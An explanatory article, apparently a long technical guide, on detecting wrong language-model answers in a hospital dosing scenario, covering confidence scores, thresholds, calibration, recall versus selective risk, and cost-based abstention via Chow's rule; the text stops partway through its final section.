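# Detecting wrong answers from language models when errors are costly: confidence scores, thresholds, abstention and human review

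## From a model's answer to a decision to use it

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to generate new text, and some of its answers to questions are wrong. A correctness detector scores how likely each answer is to be correct, so that a system can hold back low-scoring answers before anyone acts on them. The running example is a hospital whose staff ask an assistant built on a language model about drug doses. In this example, 900 of every 1,000 answers are correct and 100 are wrong.

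Hospitals already run assistants of this kind. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Yuksel, 2025) describes one inside the patient-record system of a European university hospital, where 1,028 users held 14,910 conversations with it in five months. *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* (Hughes, 2026) reports that OpenEvidence, which claims that almost two-thirds of US physicians use its medical search tool, now offers hospitals free systemwide deployment. Three months earlier, *UW Researchers Flag Errors in Popular AI Clinical Tool* (UW–Madison School of Pharmacy, 2026) reported that the same tool made mistakes in dosing a heart medication.

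An error rate of one in ten keeps the arithmetic easy and is plausible. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested language models and clinical search tools on real cases that physicians had sent to specialists for advice. Depending on the model, the advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the system left out something the patient needed, so an answer can be wrong without containing a false statement. In the hospital example, an answer counts as wrong if a staff member who followed it would give the wrong dose, whether because a number is wrong or a warning is missing.

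The wording of the answers doesn't show which 100 are wrong. A model builds sentences from words that are likely to follow one another, so a sentence with the wrong number of milligrams reads as smoothly as one with the right number. In *User Beware*, Hambrick, Dubinsky and colleagues (2026) gave the free versions of six chatbots three vignettes about antibiotic doses for patients with failing kidneys. Agreement with the medical literature averaged 63%. Claude, Microsoft Copilot and Perplexity each scored 69.3%, but Claude acknowledged uncertainty in all 18 of its answers, Perplexity in six and Copilot in one. A caveat on every answer doesn't help find the wrong ones. In one case, a two-year-old on dialysis, Claude worked through the clearance equations correctly but then recommended 320 to 400 mg a day, when the child's weight called for 800 to 1,200 mg. The study used only three vignettes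 and free models from the summer of 2025, so it can't give a reliable error rate for current systems, but it does show that an answer's tone can be a poor guide to its accuracy.

### One answer's path through the system

Suppose a nurse asks for the maintenance dose of an antibiotic in a patient with poor kidney function. The model answers with a dose, an interval and a sentence of reasoning. Before the nurse sees the answer, the detector gives it a confidence score, say 0.72, on a scale where higher means more likely to be correct. Many researchers instead report an uncertainty score, where higher means less likely to be correct. The detector may work from the probabilities that the model assigned to its own words, from the agreement among several answers to the same question, or from a number that the model gives when prompted for its confidence. With all of these methods, the score is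 an estimate, and someone has to check the dose against a reliable source to find out whether it is right.

The system then compares the score with a threshold, which the hospital sets by weighing the harm of a missed error against the burden of a needless check. Suppose the threshold is 0.80. An answer at 0.85 would be an accepted answer, which the nurse would use without further review. The answer at 0.72 is a flagged answer, which the hospital can handle by abstention or referral. In abstention, the system withholds the answer and shows a notice that it has none to give, so the nurse turns to the dosing handbook. In referral, the system sends the answer, or only the question, to a pharmacist.

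In the standard design, the system abstains when uncertainty is high and passes the input to a human operator. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues) describes this design for fields such as healthcare, where errors have serious consequences. *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey by Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), likewise treats rejecting high-uncertainty outputs as a primary way to act on uncertainty scores. The model still makes 100 errors per 1,000 answers, because the detector corrects none of them and affects only which ones are sent to the operator.

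### The four outcomes

An answer is either wrong or correct, and the system either flags it or accepts it. Suppose the hospital later checks all 1,000 answers by hand and counts how many fall into each of the four combinations.

| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong** | 80 (error caught) | 20 (error missed) | 100 |
| **Correct** | 180 (false alarm) | 720 (useful answer) | 900 |
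| **Total** | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

The 20 missed errors are dangerous because nobody reviews them before a patient receives the drug. The 180 false alarms do no direct harm, but each one takes up a pharmacist's time or leaves a nurse without a correct answer.

All the rates that describe such a system are fractions of these counts.

| Rate | In words | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Base error rate | wrong answers, out of all answers | 100/1,000 = 10% |
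| Error recall | flagged wrong answers, out of all wrong answers | 80/100 = 80% |
| False alarm rate | flagged correct answers, out of all correct answers | 180/900 = 20% |
| Coverage | accepted answers, out of all answers | 740/1,000 = 74% |
| Selective risk | accepted wrong answers, out of all accepted answers | 20/740 = 2.7% |
| Accepted-answer precision | accepted correct answers, out of all accepted answers | 720/740 = 97.3% |
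| Flag precision | flagged wrong answers, out of all flagged answers | 80/260 = 30.8% |

Selective risk and accepted-answer precision always add up to one, so they give the same information. Error recall gives different information from selective risk, although both depend on the same 20 missed errors. Those 20 are a fifth of the 100 errors the model made but less than 3% of the 740 answers that staff used, and a vendor could truthfully quote either figure.

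Selective risk and flag precision also depend on how often the model is wrong. Error recall and the false alarm rate don't change merely because the model makes more or fewer errors, since the first is calculated only from wrong answers and the second only from correct ones. Suppose the hospital switches to a model that makes 50 errors per 1,000 answers, and the detector still flags 80% of wrong answers and 20% of correct ones. Now 10 wrong and 760 correct answers pass, so selective risk drops from 2.7% to 1.3% even though the detector hasn't improved. Flag precision drops from 31% to 17%, because only 40 of the 230 flagged answers are wrong. A pharmacist reviewing the flagged answers would find that about five out of six were correct.

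Readers of the research literature should check whether a paper counts correct answers or errors as "positives". *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026), like many papers, counts correct answers. The true positive rate, or recall, is then the share of correct answers that pass the threshold. In the hospital that is 720 out of 900, which also happens to be 80%, but it doesn't measure how many errors the threshold catches.

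### Ranking and calibration

Each figure so far applies to one threshold, but two important properties of a score, discrimination and calibration, don't depend on the threshold. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, call a score discriminative if correct answers tend to receive higher values than wrong ones. This property, also called ranking, concerns the order of the scores rather than their values. They call a score calibrated if answers with a score of *p* are correct about *p* of the time, so that about nine in ten answers scored 0.9 are right.

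The usual measure of how well a confidence score ranks correct answers above wrong ones is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The curve plots the share of correct answers accepted against the share of wrong answers accepted as the threshold moves from the top of the scale to the bottom. A score that separates the two groups perfectly gives a curve through the top-left corner, where the threshold accepts all the correct answers and none of the wrong ones, while random scores give a diagonal line. The hospital's threshold is one point on its detector's curve, where it accepts 80% of correct answers and 20%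 of wrong ones.

Expected calibration error is a common measure of calibration, and its ideal value is zero. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) calculates it by sorting answers into bins by confidence, usually ten of equal width, and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bins.

A score can have either quality without the other, as an example with five answers shows. Three of the answers are correct and two are wrong, and two detectors have scored all five.

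| Answer | Correct? | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| 2 | yes | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| 3 | yes | 0.97 | 0.60 |
| 4 | no | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| 5 | no | 0.95 | 0.60 |

Three correct and two wrong answers make six pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Detector A gives the correct answer the higher score in all six, so its AUROC is 1. If answers 3 and 4 swapped scores, it would rank five of the six pairs correctly and its AUROC would be 0.83. But Detector A's scores are far too high to be read as probabilities. All five fall in the top bin, where the average confidence is 0.97 and only 60% of the answers are correct, so the calibration error is 0.37. A nurse who read 0.95 as a 95% chance of being right would trust a wrong answer.

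Unlike detector A, detector B is perfectly calibrated but cannot separate correct answers from wrong ones. It scores every answer 0.60, and 60% of them are correct. All six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer are ties, so its AUROC is 0.5. Any threshold would either accept all five answers or flag all five. With detector A, a threshold of 0.965 would separate the correct answers from the wrong ones exactly, but someone would have to know to set it there.

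Detector A's poor calibration is less serious than detector B's poor ranking, because only the calibration is easy to repair. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) proves that a strictly increasing rescaling of a score does not change its AUROC, since every pair stays in the same order. Detector A's scores could therefore be rescaled so that those of 0.97 and above move close to 1 and the two lower scores move close to 0, which would remove most of the calibration error. Rescaling cannot help detector B, because equal scores stay equal. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) concludes more generally that poor ranking is harder to fix than poor calibration, with an exception for methods that do more than rescale because they use further information about each case.

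Vashurin and colleagues found that raw uncertainty scores rank outputs well but confuse users. Converting the scores into something easier to interpret required a calibration set, a held-out batch of answers whose quality was known. One of their methods sorts these answers into bins by raw score and gives each new answer the average quality of its bin. A nurse could read that number directly as an estimate of the answer's quality, though binning can also change the original ranking.

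Real scores often fall short on both counts. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, asked eight models 230 consumer questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, such as whether it was too soon for another tablet, and had each model state its confidence from 1 to 10. Depending on the model, 44.8% to 62.2% of the final answers were right, and the calibration error of the stated confidence was 0.234 to 0.405, about as bad as detector A's. Rescaling the scores would not have fixed the larger problem, which was that average confidence differed only modestly between right and wrong answers. Five of the eight were small open models, and the strongest systems of late 2026 may well do better. Del and colleagues asked three mid-sized reasoning models for a single statement of confidence and measured an average AUROC of 0.70 on health questions and 0.57, not far above chance,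 on law questions.

Even a well-calibrated score that separates right answers from wrong ones well leaves some errors near the top of its range. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of models that make decisions of a fixed type, found AUROCs between 0.80 and 0.96. Among answers with a confidence of 0.97 or more, one system, Jev, still made 6 errors in 819 answers in Portuguese and 5 in 862 in English. These results are consistent with good calibration, since a calibrated score of 0.97 allows three wrong answers in a hundred. But a threshold of 0.97 or lower would have accepted all 11 errors.

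## Catching errors and trusting accepted answers are different targets

Suppose the hospital considers two other thresholds for the same detector, one more lenient than 0.80 and one stricter. The lenient threshold catches 60% of the wrong answers and flags 5% of the correct ones, while the strict threshold catches 95% of the wrong answers and flags 40% of the correct ones. On the 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, the two thresholds compare as follows.

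| | Lenient | Threshold 0.80 | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error recall | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| False alarm rate | 5% | 20% | 40% |
| Errors accepted | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Answers flagged | 105 | 260 | 455 |
| Accepted-answer precision | 95.5% | 97.3% | 99.1% |
| Flag precision | 57% | 31% | 21% |

Error recall and accepted-answer precision both rise from left to right, but they measure different things. A safety officer who wants to know what share of the model's errors reached the wards needs error recall. Under the lenient setting 40% of errors got through, and under the strict one 5% did. Accepted-answer precision is more useful to a nurse looking at a single accepted answer, because it gives the chance that the answer is wrong, which is 4.5% under the lenient setting and 0.9% under the strict one.

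The strict setting flags 350 more answers than the lenient one and catches 35 more errors, which is ten extra checks for each extra error caught. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed error does and how much work a check takes.

### How the two are connected

Let *e* be the base error rate, *r* the error recall and *f* the false alarm rate. A share *e* of all answers is wrong, and 1 − *r* of those pass the threshold, so accepted wrong answers make up *e*(1 − *r*) of the total. Correct answers are a share 1 − *e*, of which 1 − *f* pass. Selective risk is the wrong part of everything that passes:

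selective risk = *e*(1 − *r*) / [*e*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *e*)(1 − *f*)]

At the strict setting, wrong answers that are accepted make up 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.005 of all answers, and correct answers that are accepted make up 0.90 × 0.60 = 0.54. The share of accepted answers that are wrong is therefore 0.005 / 0.545, or 0.9%.

The formula is easier to read as odds, meaning accepted wrong answers divided by accepted correct ones:

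odds of error after filtering = [*e* / (1 − *e*)] × [(1 − *r*) / (1 − *f*)]

The first factor is the odds of error before any filtering, which depend on the model and the questions. The second factor depends on the detector and its threshold, and is 0.42 for the lenient setting and 0.083 for the strict one. The strict setting therefore cuts the odds of error to a twelfth, from 1:9 to 1:108. Error recall appears only in the second factor, so the nurse can't judge from it alone how far to trust an answer.

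Raising the threshold can never lower error recall, since every answer below the old threshold is also below the new one. But it lowers selective risk only if the newly flagged answers are wrong more often than the previously accepted answers were. Moving from the lenient to the strict setting meets this condition, because 10% of the 350 newly flagged answers are wrong, compared with 4.5% of the answers the lenient setting accepts. The condition can fail near the top of the scale, where the remaining errors are confidently wrong answers. Suppose the hospital raises the strict threshold further and flags another 100 answers, all of them correct. Error recall stays at 95%, but the 5 remaining errors are now among 445 accepted answers instead of 545, so selective risk rises from 0.9% to 1.1%.

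### What "high recall" and "high precision" mean

Papers differ in whether they count wrong or correct answers as "positive", which changes what recall and precision measure.

| Term | Positive class | What it measures | Lenient | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | wrong answers | error recall | 60% | 95% |
| Precision | wrong answers | flag precision | 57% | 21% |
| Recall | correct answers | share of correct answers accepted | 95% | 60% |
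| Precision | correct answers | accepted-answer precision | 95.5% | 99.1% |

The strict setting has high recall and low precision when wrong answers are the positive class, but high precision and low recall when correct answers are. A manager who asks for "high recall" could therefore get the strict setting from one engineer and the lenient setting from another. The meaning of "false positive" also changes: it is a false alarm when wrong answers are the positive class and a missed error when correct answers are.

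*Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) treats wrong answers as the positive class, unlike the fact-checking paper mentioned earlier. Other papers mix the two conventions. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2025) defines recall as the share of wrong answers caught, but its main performance measure uses the precision of the answers the system keeps. Both choices are sensible, but this recall and this precision come from different halves of the table above.

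"Precision" also has looser uses. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) call a task "precision-sensitive" when false alarms have serious consequences, but they control the false alarm rate, which isn't precision under either convention. In *Retrieval, not hallucinations, will be the limiting factor* (2026), a paper on clinical tools, an error of precision is a claim that the patient's data don't support, and an error of recall is an omission. These terms describe the contents of a single answer and don't involve a threshold. A vendor requirement is clearer if it spells out the fraction, such as "wrong answers flagged, out of all wrong answers".

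### The base error rate pulls them apart

Suppose the same detector runs with the same two settings on easier or harder questions, and its error recall and false alarm rate stay fixed.

| Wrong answers per 1,000 | Setting | Error recall | Errors accepted | Accepted-answer precision | Answers flagged | Flag precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Lenient | 60% | 8 | 99.1% | 61 | 20% |
| 20 | Strict | 95% | 1 | 99.8% | 411 | 5% |
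| 100 | Lenient | 60% | 40 | 95.5% | 105 | 57% |
| 100 | Strict | 95% | 5 | 99.1% | 455 | 21% |
| 300 | Lenient | 60% | 120 | 84.7% | 215 | 84% |
| 300 | Strict | 95% | 15 | 96.6% | 565 | 50% |

A hospital that meets its target for catching errors can badly miss its target for the accuracy of accepted answers, and vice versa. When 2% of answers are wrong, 99.1% of those accepted under the lenient setting are correct, but that setting misses 40% of the errors. The strict setting catches 95% of the errors when 30% of answers are wrong, yet about one in 29 accepted answers is wrong.

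When errors are rare, accepted-answer precision can be a poor measure of how many a detector catches. For example, in *HalluPeer* (Lin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), two experts compared 1,161 peer reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, with the papers under review and found 20 reviews with false or unsupported claims. People wrote the reviews, so this isn't the base rate for language model answers, but the detectors were language models and the same arithmetic applies.

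| Detector | Errors caught | False alarms | Accepted reviews without an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0 | 98.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, without special training | 14 of 20 | 388 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17 of 20 | 3 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-32B, trained for the task | 20 of 20 | 252 | 100% |

Error recall ranges from 0% to 100% in this table, while accepted-answer precision varies by less than two percentage points. Qwen2.5-7B misses six of the 20 errors and raises 388 false alarms, yet 753 of the 759 reviews it accepted were sound. With only 20 errors, the recall figures are rough. A detector that catches 86% of errors in the long run would find all 20 about one time in twenty.

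Conversely, two detectors can catch nearly the same share of errors but leave different risks in the answers they accept. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests models that look for fabricated or incorrect references. Claude Opus 4.7 caught 90.6% of the bad references and DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91.1%, but Opus wrongly flagged 15% of the good references and DeepSeek flagged 70%. DeepSeek therefore accepted far fewer good references, so the bad ones it missed made up a larger share of what it accepted. If 30% of references were bad, the formula gives an accepted-answer precision of 95.5% for Opus and 88.7% for DeepSeek.

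In *Towards Trustworthy AI for Glioma Diagnosis*, Mosquera Rojas, van der Voort and colleagues (2026) measured performance on both targets for a system that reads brain scans. The system was wrong about a chromosome deletion in 10% of cases and about tumour grade in 29%. Flags on grade were more often real errors (precision averaged over thresholds was 0.59, against 0.37 for the deletion), but the grades the system kept were also more often wrong (average selective risk was 0.12, against 0.03). Much of both differences comes from the higher error rate on grade, since the uncertainty score separated errors from correct answers somewhat better for the deletion (AUROC 0.84 against 0.78).

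Base error rates vary this much in language models too. *HalluScan* (2026) found that small models got 2.5% of multiple-choice commonsense questions wrong, 74% of open-domain questions and 93% of a set of deliberately misleading ones. Mean detection quality fell from 0.66 on the commonsense questions to 0.545 on the open-domain ones. The hospital table is therefore simplified in keeping *r* and *f* fixed, since harder questions may both raise the base error rate and weaken the detector.

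The two targets differ even with perfect ranking. Seifi and colleagues give a ceiling for coverage. A system with accuracy *a* and a selective risk limit of *s* can accept at most *a*/(1 − *s*) of its answers, made up of all the correct ones and as many wrong ones as the limit allows. If the hospital's model were right 98% of the time and the limit were 1%, the ceiling would be about 99% of answers. A perfect detector used to that limit would accept 989 of 1,000 answers, including 9 of the 20 wrong ones, even though it had ranked all 20 below every correct answer.

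Because of the same ceiling, a better model can matter more than a better detector when the limit is on selective risk. Across 12 models that answer questions about images, Seifi and colleagues found average AUROCs between 0.67 and 0.75. The share of questions a model could answer with at most 20% of its answers wrong ranged from 0.20 to 0.61, and was generally higher for more accurate models.

### Which target fits which use

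Accepted-answer precision is the natural target when each user acts on one answer that nobody reviews. Errors the hospital caught in the other 999 answers don't help the nurse who acts on this one. But the precision figure has to describe the nurse's own kind of question. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 questions concern children, and the model gets 30% of those wrong but only 5% of the 800 about adults. The strict setting still accepts 5 errors in 545 answers overall, but the error rate is 0.4% for adults (2 in 458) and 3.4% for children (3 in 87). A nurse on the children's ward who relied on the hospital-wide precision of 99.1% would underestimate the risk almost fourfold.

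Error recall is the better target when an institution is responsible for total harm. Accepted-answer precision doesn't change with volume, but the number of injured patients does. If the model had given one answer for each of the 14,910 conversations at the European hospital mentioned earlier, with the example's error rates, staff would have used about 600 wrong answers under the lenient setting and 75 under the strict one. But recall is only the share of errors caught, so 95% recall leaves three times as many errors when the model makes three times as many. Such an institution should also track the expected number of missed errors, which is *e*(1 − *r*) times the number of answers.

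Rare, grave errors need their own recall target. If two answers in 1,000 recommend ten times the safe dose, 99.8% of answers are free of that error before any detector runs, so a 99% precision target would not reveal it. Overall error recall could also hide the problem, because the strict setting might catch 95 of the 100 errors and still let both overdoses through. The hospital would have to collect examples of such overdoses and measure what share the detector flags.

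A cap on flags makes sense when reviewers are scarce. The share of answers flagged is *er* + (1 − *e*)*f*, and when errors are rare, almost all flags are false alarms. Kim and colleagues describe a conference that checks its submissions for fabricated references, and they assume about 2% of references are bad. Their measured rates imply the following for 1,000 references, 20 of them bad.

| Model | Bad references caught | References flagged |
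|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 10 | about 59 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 18 | about 169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 18 | about 706 |

A conference that can check only 60 references per 1,000 would have to use Gemini and miss half the bad ones. Kim and colleagues advise such a conference to look for a low false alarm rate with usable recall. They prefer high recall where a missed fabrication does far more harm than an extra flag, or where a later human check can filter out false alarms. They also favour recall where bad references are common, as in a queue of suspicious cases, because more of the flags are then correct. As the share of bad references rose, the models' ranking by flag precision barely changed, but precision itself changed a great deal. For Opus, it rose from 3% when 0.5% of references were bad to 72% when 30% were.

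### Whether to set two targets at once

There is a good case for setting both safety targets when the base error rate is unknown or likely to move. Rearranging the formula gives the error recall needed to keep selective risk at or below a limit *s*:

*r* ≥ 1 − [*s* / (1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *e*) / *e*] × (1 − *f*)

Suppose the hospital wants at least 95% error recall and at least 99% accepted-answer precision, and the false alarm rate stays at 40%. If 10% of answers are wrong, meeting the precision target requires about 94.5% recall, so the two targets are nearly equivalent. If 2% are wrong, it requires only 70% recall, so the recall target is stricter and determines the threshold. If 30% are wrong, it requires 98.6% recall, so the precision target determines the threshold. A hospital opening its assistant to a new department may not know what share of answers will be wrong, and setting both targets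 protects it in all three cases.

Both targets can push the threshold up, and neither limits how high it goes. A system that accepted only ten of the 1,000 answers, all correct, would have perfect error recall and perfect accepted-answer precision, but the staff would soon stop using it. It is therefore usually more useful to pair a safety target with a cap on flags or a minimum coverage. Suppose the hospital can review at most 300 answers per 1,000. The 0.80 threshold stays within that cap, with 260 flags, but catches only 80% of errors. Catching 95% takes 455 flags, so no threshold on this detector meets both the cap and a 95% recall target. The hospital then has to find more reviewers, tolerate more missed errors, or get a better model or detector, and it should learn this before the assistant goes live.

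A sensible specification would therefore include the safety target that fits the use and a limit on flagged answers. If the mix of questions may change, it would also include the other safety target.

### Why F1 and accuracy hide the choice

Many papers avoid choosing a target by reporting one combined score, such as F1 or accuracy. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. With wrong answers as the positive class, it equals 2 × errors caught / (2 × errors caught + false alarms + missed errors). Accuracy is the share of all answers that are either wrong and flagged or correct and accepted. Both scores give the same weight to missing an overdose in a wrong answer as to needlessly checking a correct one.

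| | No detector | Lenient | Threshold 0.80 | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors accepted | 100 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 91.5% | 80% | 63.5% |
| F1, wrong answers positive | 0 | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
| F1, correct answers positive | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.75 |

The strict setting has far lower accuracy than using no detector, although it lets through 5 errors instead of 100. The lenient setting has a higher F1 than the strict one whether correct or wrong answers are the positive class, and when correct answers are, using no detector also beats the strict setting. A weighted F1 can favour recall, but the result depends on the weight. If recall counts twice as much as precision, the lenient setting still scores higher (0.59 to 0.56), but if it counts three times as much, the strict setting does (0.70 to 0.60). Someone has to justify that weight, and it's clearer to argue directly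 about how much harm a missed error does and how much work a check takes.

Two detectors with nearly the same F1 can also behave differently. In tests by Kim and colleagues, Mistral Large scored 0.742 and Qwen3-235B scored 0.744. Mistral caught 72% of the bad references and wrongly flagged 25% of the good ones, while Qwen caught 86% and wrongly flagged 53%. More than half the references in that test were bad, so false alarms could lower F1 only a little. If 2% of the references at a conference were bad, about one in 18 of Mistral's flags would be correct, and one in 31 of Qwen's.

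Accuracy is a misleading measure of the underlying model in the same way. The brain-scan system of Mosquera Rojas and colleagues was 90% accurate on the chromosome deletion, but 205 of the 230 patients didn't have the deletion, so a program that always answered "no deletion" would have been 89% accurate. The system's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on patients with the deletion and its accuracy on patients without it, was 0.56, where 0.50 is chance.

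A detector can become more accurate overall yet catch fewer errors at the threshold a deployment needs. Chegini and colleagues compared detectors that reason in writing before judging with detectors that judge immediately. Reasoning tended to raise accuracy. One reasoning detector, which checked answers against source documents, caught 82.9% of unsupported answers at its default threshold, with a false alarm rate of 17.3%, but only 35.4% when the researchers held false alarms to 1%. On a related task, detecting unsafe text, a model held to the same 1% limit caught 13.8% of unsafe cases with reasoning and 40.0% without it. Reasoning had pushed the scores towards the extremes, so many of the model's mistakes had nearly the same confidence as its correct judgements, and a strict threshold could no longer separate them.

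## Setting the threshold from the costs of errors and reviews

A hospital that can put one cost on a missed error and another on a check can calculate its threshold. Let an accepted wrong answer cost *L* and a flag cost *c*, in any common unit, and let an accepted correct answer cost nothing. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct, accepting it costs (1 − *p*)*L* on average, since the hospital pays *L* only when the answer is wrong. Flagging it costs *c* either way. Accepting is cheaper when (1 − *p*)*L* is less than *c*, which is the same as

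*p* > 1 − *c*/*L*

If an error costs 100 and a check costs 5, the threshold is 0.95. An answer with a confidence of 0.97 has an expected loss of 3, less than the cost of a check, so staff should use it. The nurse's antibiotic answer, with a confidence of 0.72, has an expected loss of 28 and should go to the pharmacist. The threshold of 0.80 used earlier would suit a hospital where an error costs only five times as much as a check.

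### Chow's rule

Researchers call this formula Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, whose papers of 1957 and 1970 both appear in Ashok Agrawala's anthology *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977). The 1957 paper is about a machine that read magnetic-ink numerals on cheques and other business documents and could reject a badly printed character instead of guessing. Chow assigned a cost to every pairing of a true character with a decision, and the machine took the decision with the lowest expected cost. The same principle works with more than two actions. *R-GCRED* (Saidi and Almulla, 2026) uses it to choose among follow-up recommendations in an experimental depression-screening system.

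The 1970 paper gives the version with a single threshold. The machine rejects a character when the most probable reading has a probability below 1 − *t*, where

*t* = (cost of a rejection − cost of a correct reading) / (cost of an error − cost of a correct reading)

If a correct reading has zero cost, *t* is *c*/*L*. The longer formula is needed when correct readings have a benefit. For example, if each one saves a nurse 1 unit of time, its cost is −1, *t* becomes 6/101, and the hospital's threshold falls from 0.95 to 0.94.

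Chow also proved that the error rate among accepted characters can't exceed *t* if the probabilities are exact. A threshold of 0.95 therefore keeps selective risk to at most 5%, and usually much lower, because many accepted answers score above 0.95.

The threshold also determines how many extra checks it takes to catch one more error. An answer right at the 0.95 threshold has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the hospital makes 20 extra checks for each additional error it catches. Those checks cost 100, the same as the error. With a stricter threshold, the last checks would cost more than the errors they catch. At 0.99, for example, it would take 100 checks to catch one more error.

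Recent work gives the same trade-off to the language model itself. One method is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer, which *Answer or Abstain* (2026) connects to Chow's loss. Another is to specify the confidence threshold it should meet, as in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026).

### What has to be true for the rule to work

Chow's rule gives the threshold with the lowest expected cost if the scores are calibrated, the hospital knows its costs, and every flagged case ends with the patient getting the right dose at a cost to the hospital of only *c*.

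Poor calibration can do damage unnoticed. Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, tested Laya, a model that picks an answer from a list of options. On questions with eleven or more options, its confidence averaged 0.95, but only 72.2% of its answers were correct. At *L* = 100, such an answer has an expected loss of about 28, but a hospital that trusted the score would estimate 5. On questions with three to five options, Laya was slightly underconfident. A single cut-off aimed at 10% errors accepted only 6.9% of all answers, and 13.0% of those were wrong. With a separate cut-off for each group of questions, 45.4% of answers were accepted and 10.3% of those were wrong. The questions were synthetic and another language model had supplied the labels, so the figures may not carry over to real traffic, but the same problem can occur wherever the same score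 corresponds to different accuracy on different kinds of question. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) had already shown that Chow's rule isn't optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposed using several thresholds, tied to the classes in the data.

The scores don't have to be accurate everywhere, though. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a cut-off of 0.8, whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96 makes no difference. The hospital needs scores that fall on the correct side of 0.95.

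Instead of using the formula, a team can try many thresholds on answers of known correctness and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tune thresholds this way in a system that passes hard questions from a small model to a larger one and then to a human expert. They minimise the error rate plus a weighted computing cost and a weighted abstention rate. The weight on abstention plays the same role as *c*/*L*, the cost of a review divided by the cost of an error, and someone still has to choose it.

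### Pricing the hospital's settings

The hospital can use the same two costs to calculate the total cost of each setting. This doesn't require calibrated scores, because the hospital only multiplies the number of errors it accepted by *L* and the number of answers it flagged by *c*. The costs for 1,000 answers when *c* = 5 are as follows.

| Setting | Errors accepted | Answers flagged | *L* = 10 | *L* = 50 | *L* = 100 | *L* = 1,000 |
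|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Lenient | 40 | 105 | **925** | 2,525 | 4,525 | 40,525 |
| Threshold 0.80 | 20 | 260 | 1,500 | **2,300** | 3,300 | 21,300 |
| Strict | 5 | 455 | 2,325 | 2,525 | **2,775** | 7,275 |
| Check everything | 0 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | **5,000** |

At *L* = 100, the strict setting costs 2,775 and the lenient one 4,525. At *L* = 10, the lenient setting is cheaper, at 925 against 2,325. The two cost the same at *L* = 50, ten times the cost of a review, because the strict setting needs 350 more reviews to catch 35 more errors, or ten reviews for each extra error. Costly errors favour high error recall because a stricter setting lowers the total cost when an error costs more than the extra reviews needed to catch it. The 0.80 threshold costs less than both settings when *L* is between about 39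 and 65.

The last column is less favorable. Once an error costs more than 545, the cost of 109 checks, it's worth checking all 545 answers that the strict setting accepts to find the 5 wrong ones. The detector saves the hospital money only when errors cost less than that. Otherwise, the hospital has to check every answer or get a better detector.

*L* = 100 may be too low. If the unit is one minute of a pharmacist's time, a check takes five minutes, and *L* = 100 means that an accepted wrong answer does as much harm, on average, as losing 100 minutes. That average includes errors that a nurse catches in time and errors that do no lasting damage. If one accepted error in 100 seriously injured a patient, and the hospital would spend 100,000 minutes (about a working year) to prevent such an injury, *L* would be at least 1,000.

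The break-even point also depends on the base error rate. Suppose only 2% of the answers are wrong and the detector's error recall and false alarm rate don't change. The strict setting still requires 350 more checks than the lenient one but catches only 7 more errors, so it is better only if an error costs more than 50 checks. If 30% are wrong, the break-even is 3.3 checks. A lenient setting can therefore be right because errors do little harm, or because they are harmful but rare. A calibrated score adjusts for the error rate automatically, since a better model's answers get higher scores and fewer of them fall below 0.95.

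### When some errors are worse than others

So far we have assumed that all wrong answers are equally serious. Chow noted in 1957 that this is unrealistic, since reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine. An asterisk in a sum of money is presumably easier to notice. Medical errors vary far more in seriousness. A tenfold dose can kill, while a misspelt brand name is usually a nuisance, unless the misspelling is the name of another drug.

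The hospital can deal with this by applying the threshold to expected harm instead of the chance of error. *A Connection Between Learning to Reject and Bhattacharyya Divergences* (2025) gives a general form of Chow's rule, which rejects an answer when its expected loss is at least *c*. To get the expected loss, the hospital multiplies the chance of each kind of error by its cost and adds the results. In the two answers below, a tenfold dose costs 1,000, a misspelling costs 2 and a check costs 5.

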